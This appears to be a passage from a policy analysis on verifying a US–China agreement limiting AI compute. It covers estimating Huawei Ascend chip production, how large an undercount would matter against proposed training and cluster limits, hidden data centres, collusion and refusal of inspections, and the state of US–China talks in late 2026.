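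A fab has no equivalent of the graphite in a nuclear reactor, which retains evidence of past plutonium production. A lithography machine may store a count of its exposures, but an operator could edit that count, and it would not distinguish Ascend wafers from wafers of phone chips. Most of the physical evidence of past production is in the chips, which their owner can move. If China left 150,000 chips out of its first declaration, later inspections of its fabs would probably never reveal the omission.

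Centrifuges that enrich uranium release distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, but Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

The nuclear record suggests that cheating would mostly happen outside declared fabs. Baker found no case in which a country diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard inspections. But the same inspections repeatedly failed to find secret facilities. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear sites in four countries, and in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) it learned about the sites mainly from intelligence agencies.

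The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreements do not require countries to account for uranium at mines and mills, so inspectors could not easily trace all of a country's uranium from the start. A chip agreement that began counting at the finished chip would have the same gap. It would have to begin with the wafer, because otherwise hidden chips would never be counted.

### How large an error matters

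A declaration 10% below Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 would leave out 150,000 chips, or about 88,000 H100e. That figure would rise to 116,000 H100e if the missing chips were all 910Cs and fall to 75,000 if they were all 950s.

88,000 H100e is slightly more than Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger, but only 6% of SpaceX's Colossus 2. A developer with that many chips could not match the largest American training runs, but the chips would matter much more under an agreement that stopped those runs.

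Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They assume that chips run at half their rated 8-bit speed during training. At that rate, 88,000 H100e would perform:

88,000 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The missing chips could reach the limit in a little over three hours. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, in ten hours. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which the chips would take about 130 days to reach. Huawei's weaker software could easily double these times, but even then only the 10²⁷ limit would be a serious obstacle.

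Some proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits proposed in Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025. The table converts these limits to H100 equivalents (H100e), using the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The last column compares each limit with Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascend chips from 2024 to 2026, about 1.59 million H100e.

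| Proposal | Rule | Limit in H100e | Share of all Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Registration and monitoring | 16 | 0.001% |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence | 101 | 0.006% |
| Aguirre | Licence | 1,011 | 0.06% |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10,100 | 0.6% |
| Aguirre | Ban | 101,000 | 6.4% |

An undercount of 88,000 H100e exceeds every limit except Aguirre's ban, and it would exceed that one too if the missing chips were all 910Cs. Inspectors using production records alone would have to account for all but 0.6% of the Ascends to rule out a hidden cluster at Miotti's ban level, a closer accounting than the US government could manage for its own plutonium.

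An agreement that only capped each country's total computing power could tolerate a larger error. The missing chips would be less than half a percent of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide, so they would hardly change the balance of computing power between the United States and China.

Searching for hidden data centres could make up for some of the error in the accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from one open study that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. Ascend chips need more power for the same amount of computing, so 10 MW of IT power would run only about 6,700 Ascend 910Cs, or 5,100 H100e. The 150,000 missing chips would need 225 to 270 MW, more than Horinger uses now.

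A single site of that size would be hard to hide. But the government could store the chips unused or divide them among about 25 sites of 10 MW each. Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in distributed training to let separate data centres work as one. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

Another suggested upper limit on hidden chips is the number produced minus the number analysts can trace to an owner. Worldwide, this leaves roughly a million chips. The subtraction is much less useful for Huawei because the number produced is itself an estimate. If Huawei made more Ascends than Epoch thinks, the extra chips would appear in neither figure.

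### Secrecy, hidden fabs and refusal

China would have strong reasons to keep inspectors out of its fabs. SMIC's yields, for example, are valuable commercial information. An honest account of past production could also contain evidence of smuggled memory, the TSMC dies bought through Sophgo, and unofficial upgrades to ASML's machines. The United States could use any of this to justify new sanctions, so China might demand a U.S. promise not to do so.

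Supporters of inspections reply that countries have accepted similar intrusions before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at the gates of former missile factories could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles without entering the factories.

Gate checks would work less well at a fab. Inspectors could count the boxes of wafers that came out, but they would have to examine some dies or test records to tell Ascends from phone chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes computer systems that might partly solve this by running an agreed test on secret data and revealing only whether the data passes. These systems are meant for AI models and training data, but similar ones could check whether production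 records balance without revealing the yield.

Baker divides secret production into three cases. To detect declared machines that make more than their owner reports, inspectors could install instruments on them, monitor purchases of materials and watch what leaves the site. They could look for undeclared machines by inspecting the fab and comparing the building with its plans. To find undeclared fabs, governments would need satellites, suppliers' sales records and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

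Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible to build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today because of the size and complexity required. For China, the more immediate problem is known fabs whose output outsiders don't know, such as the Huawei-linked plants in Shenzhen. A declaration that covered only the fabs that Huawei and SMIC formally own could omit these plants even if every number in it were true.

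Collusion is a greater threat to the accounts, because every company that handles a future Ascend chip could be under the same government's authority, and that government could tell them all to keep a second set of books. Baker and colleagues would rely on interviews, protected whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to uncover this. An expert with experience in chip manufacturing told them that even changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals and becomes known to many people in the company. Falsifying production records would probably also involve many people, across several companies, but Baker and colleagues admit that their detection methods might not work against a small, carefully chosen group.

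Baker and colleagues suggest treating a country's refusal to grant access as a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear cases. The other side could ask for an explanation, then demand closer inspections or a temporary shutdown, and then impose penalties. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require any factory that inspectors can't monitor to stop making AI chips.

Under the draft, a council must approve short-notice inspections by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Unless another part of the agreement overrides this rule, either country could block an inspection of its own fabs. Penalties for breaking the rules can also fail. North Korea left the nuclear treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

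### US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China were still far from exchanging chip counts in late 2026. After a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control.

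US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). None of these commitments would require either country to declare its chips or open its fabs to inspection.

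Delay in reaching an agreement makes a baseline harder to establish. At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2026, Huawei makes Ascend chips equivalent to about 73,000 H100s every month, and inspectors would have to reconstruct that production from old records. China could preserve those records now without showing them to anyone. Shavit suggests that AI developers publish a hash of their training records, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. SMIC, CXMT and Huawei could do the same with their production logs each month. Inspectors could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the logs after an agreement became likely, though they would still have to check whether the original entries were true.
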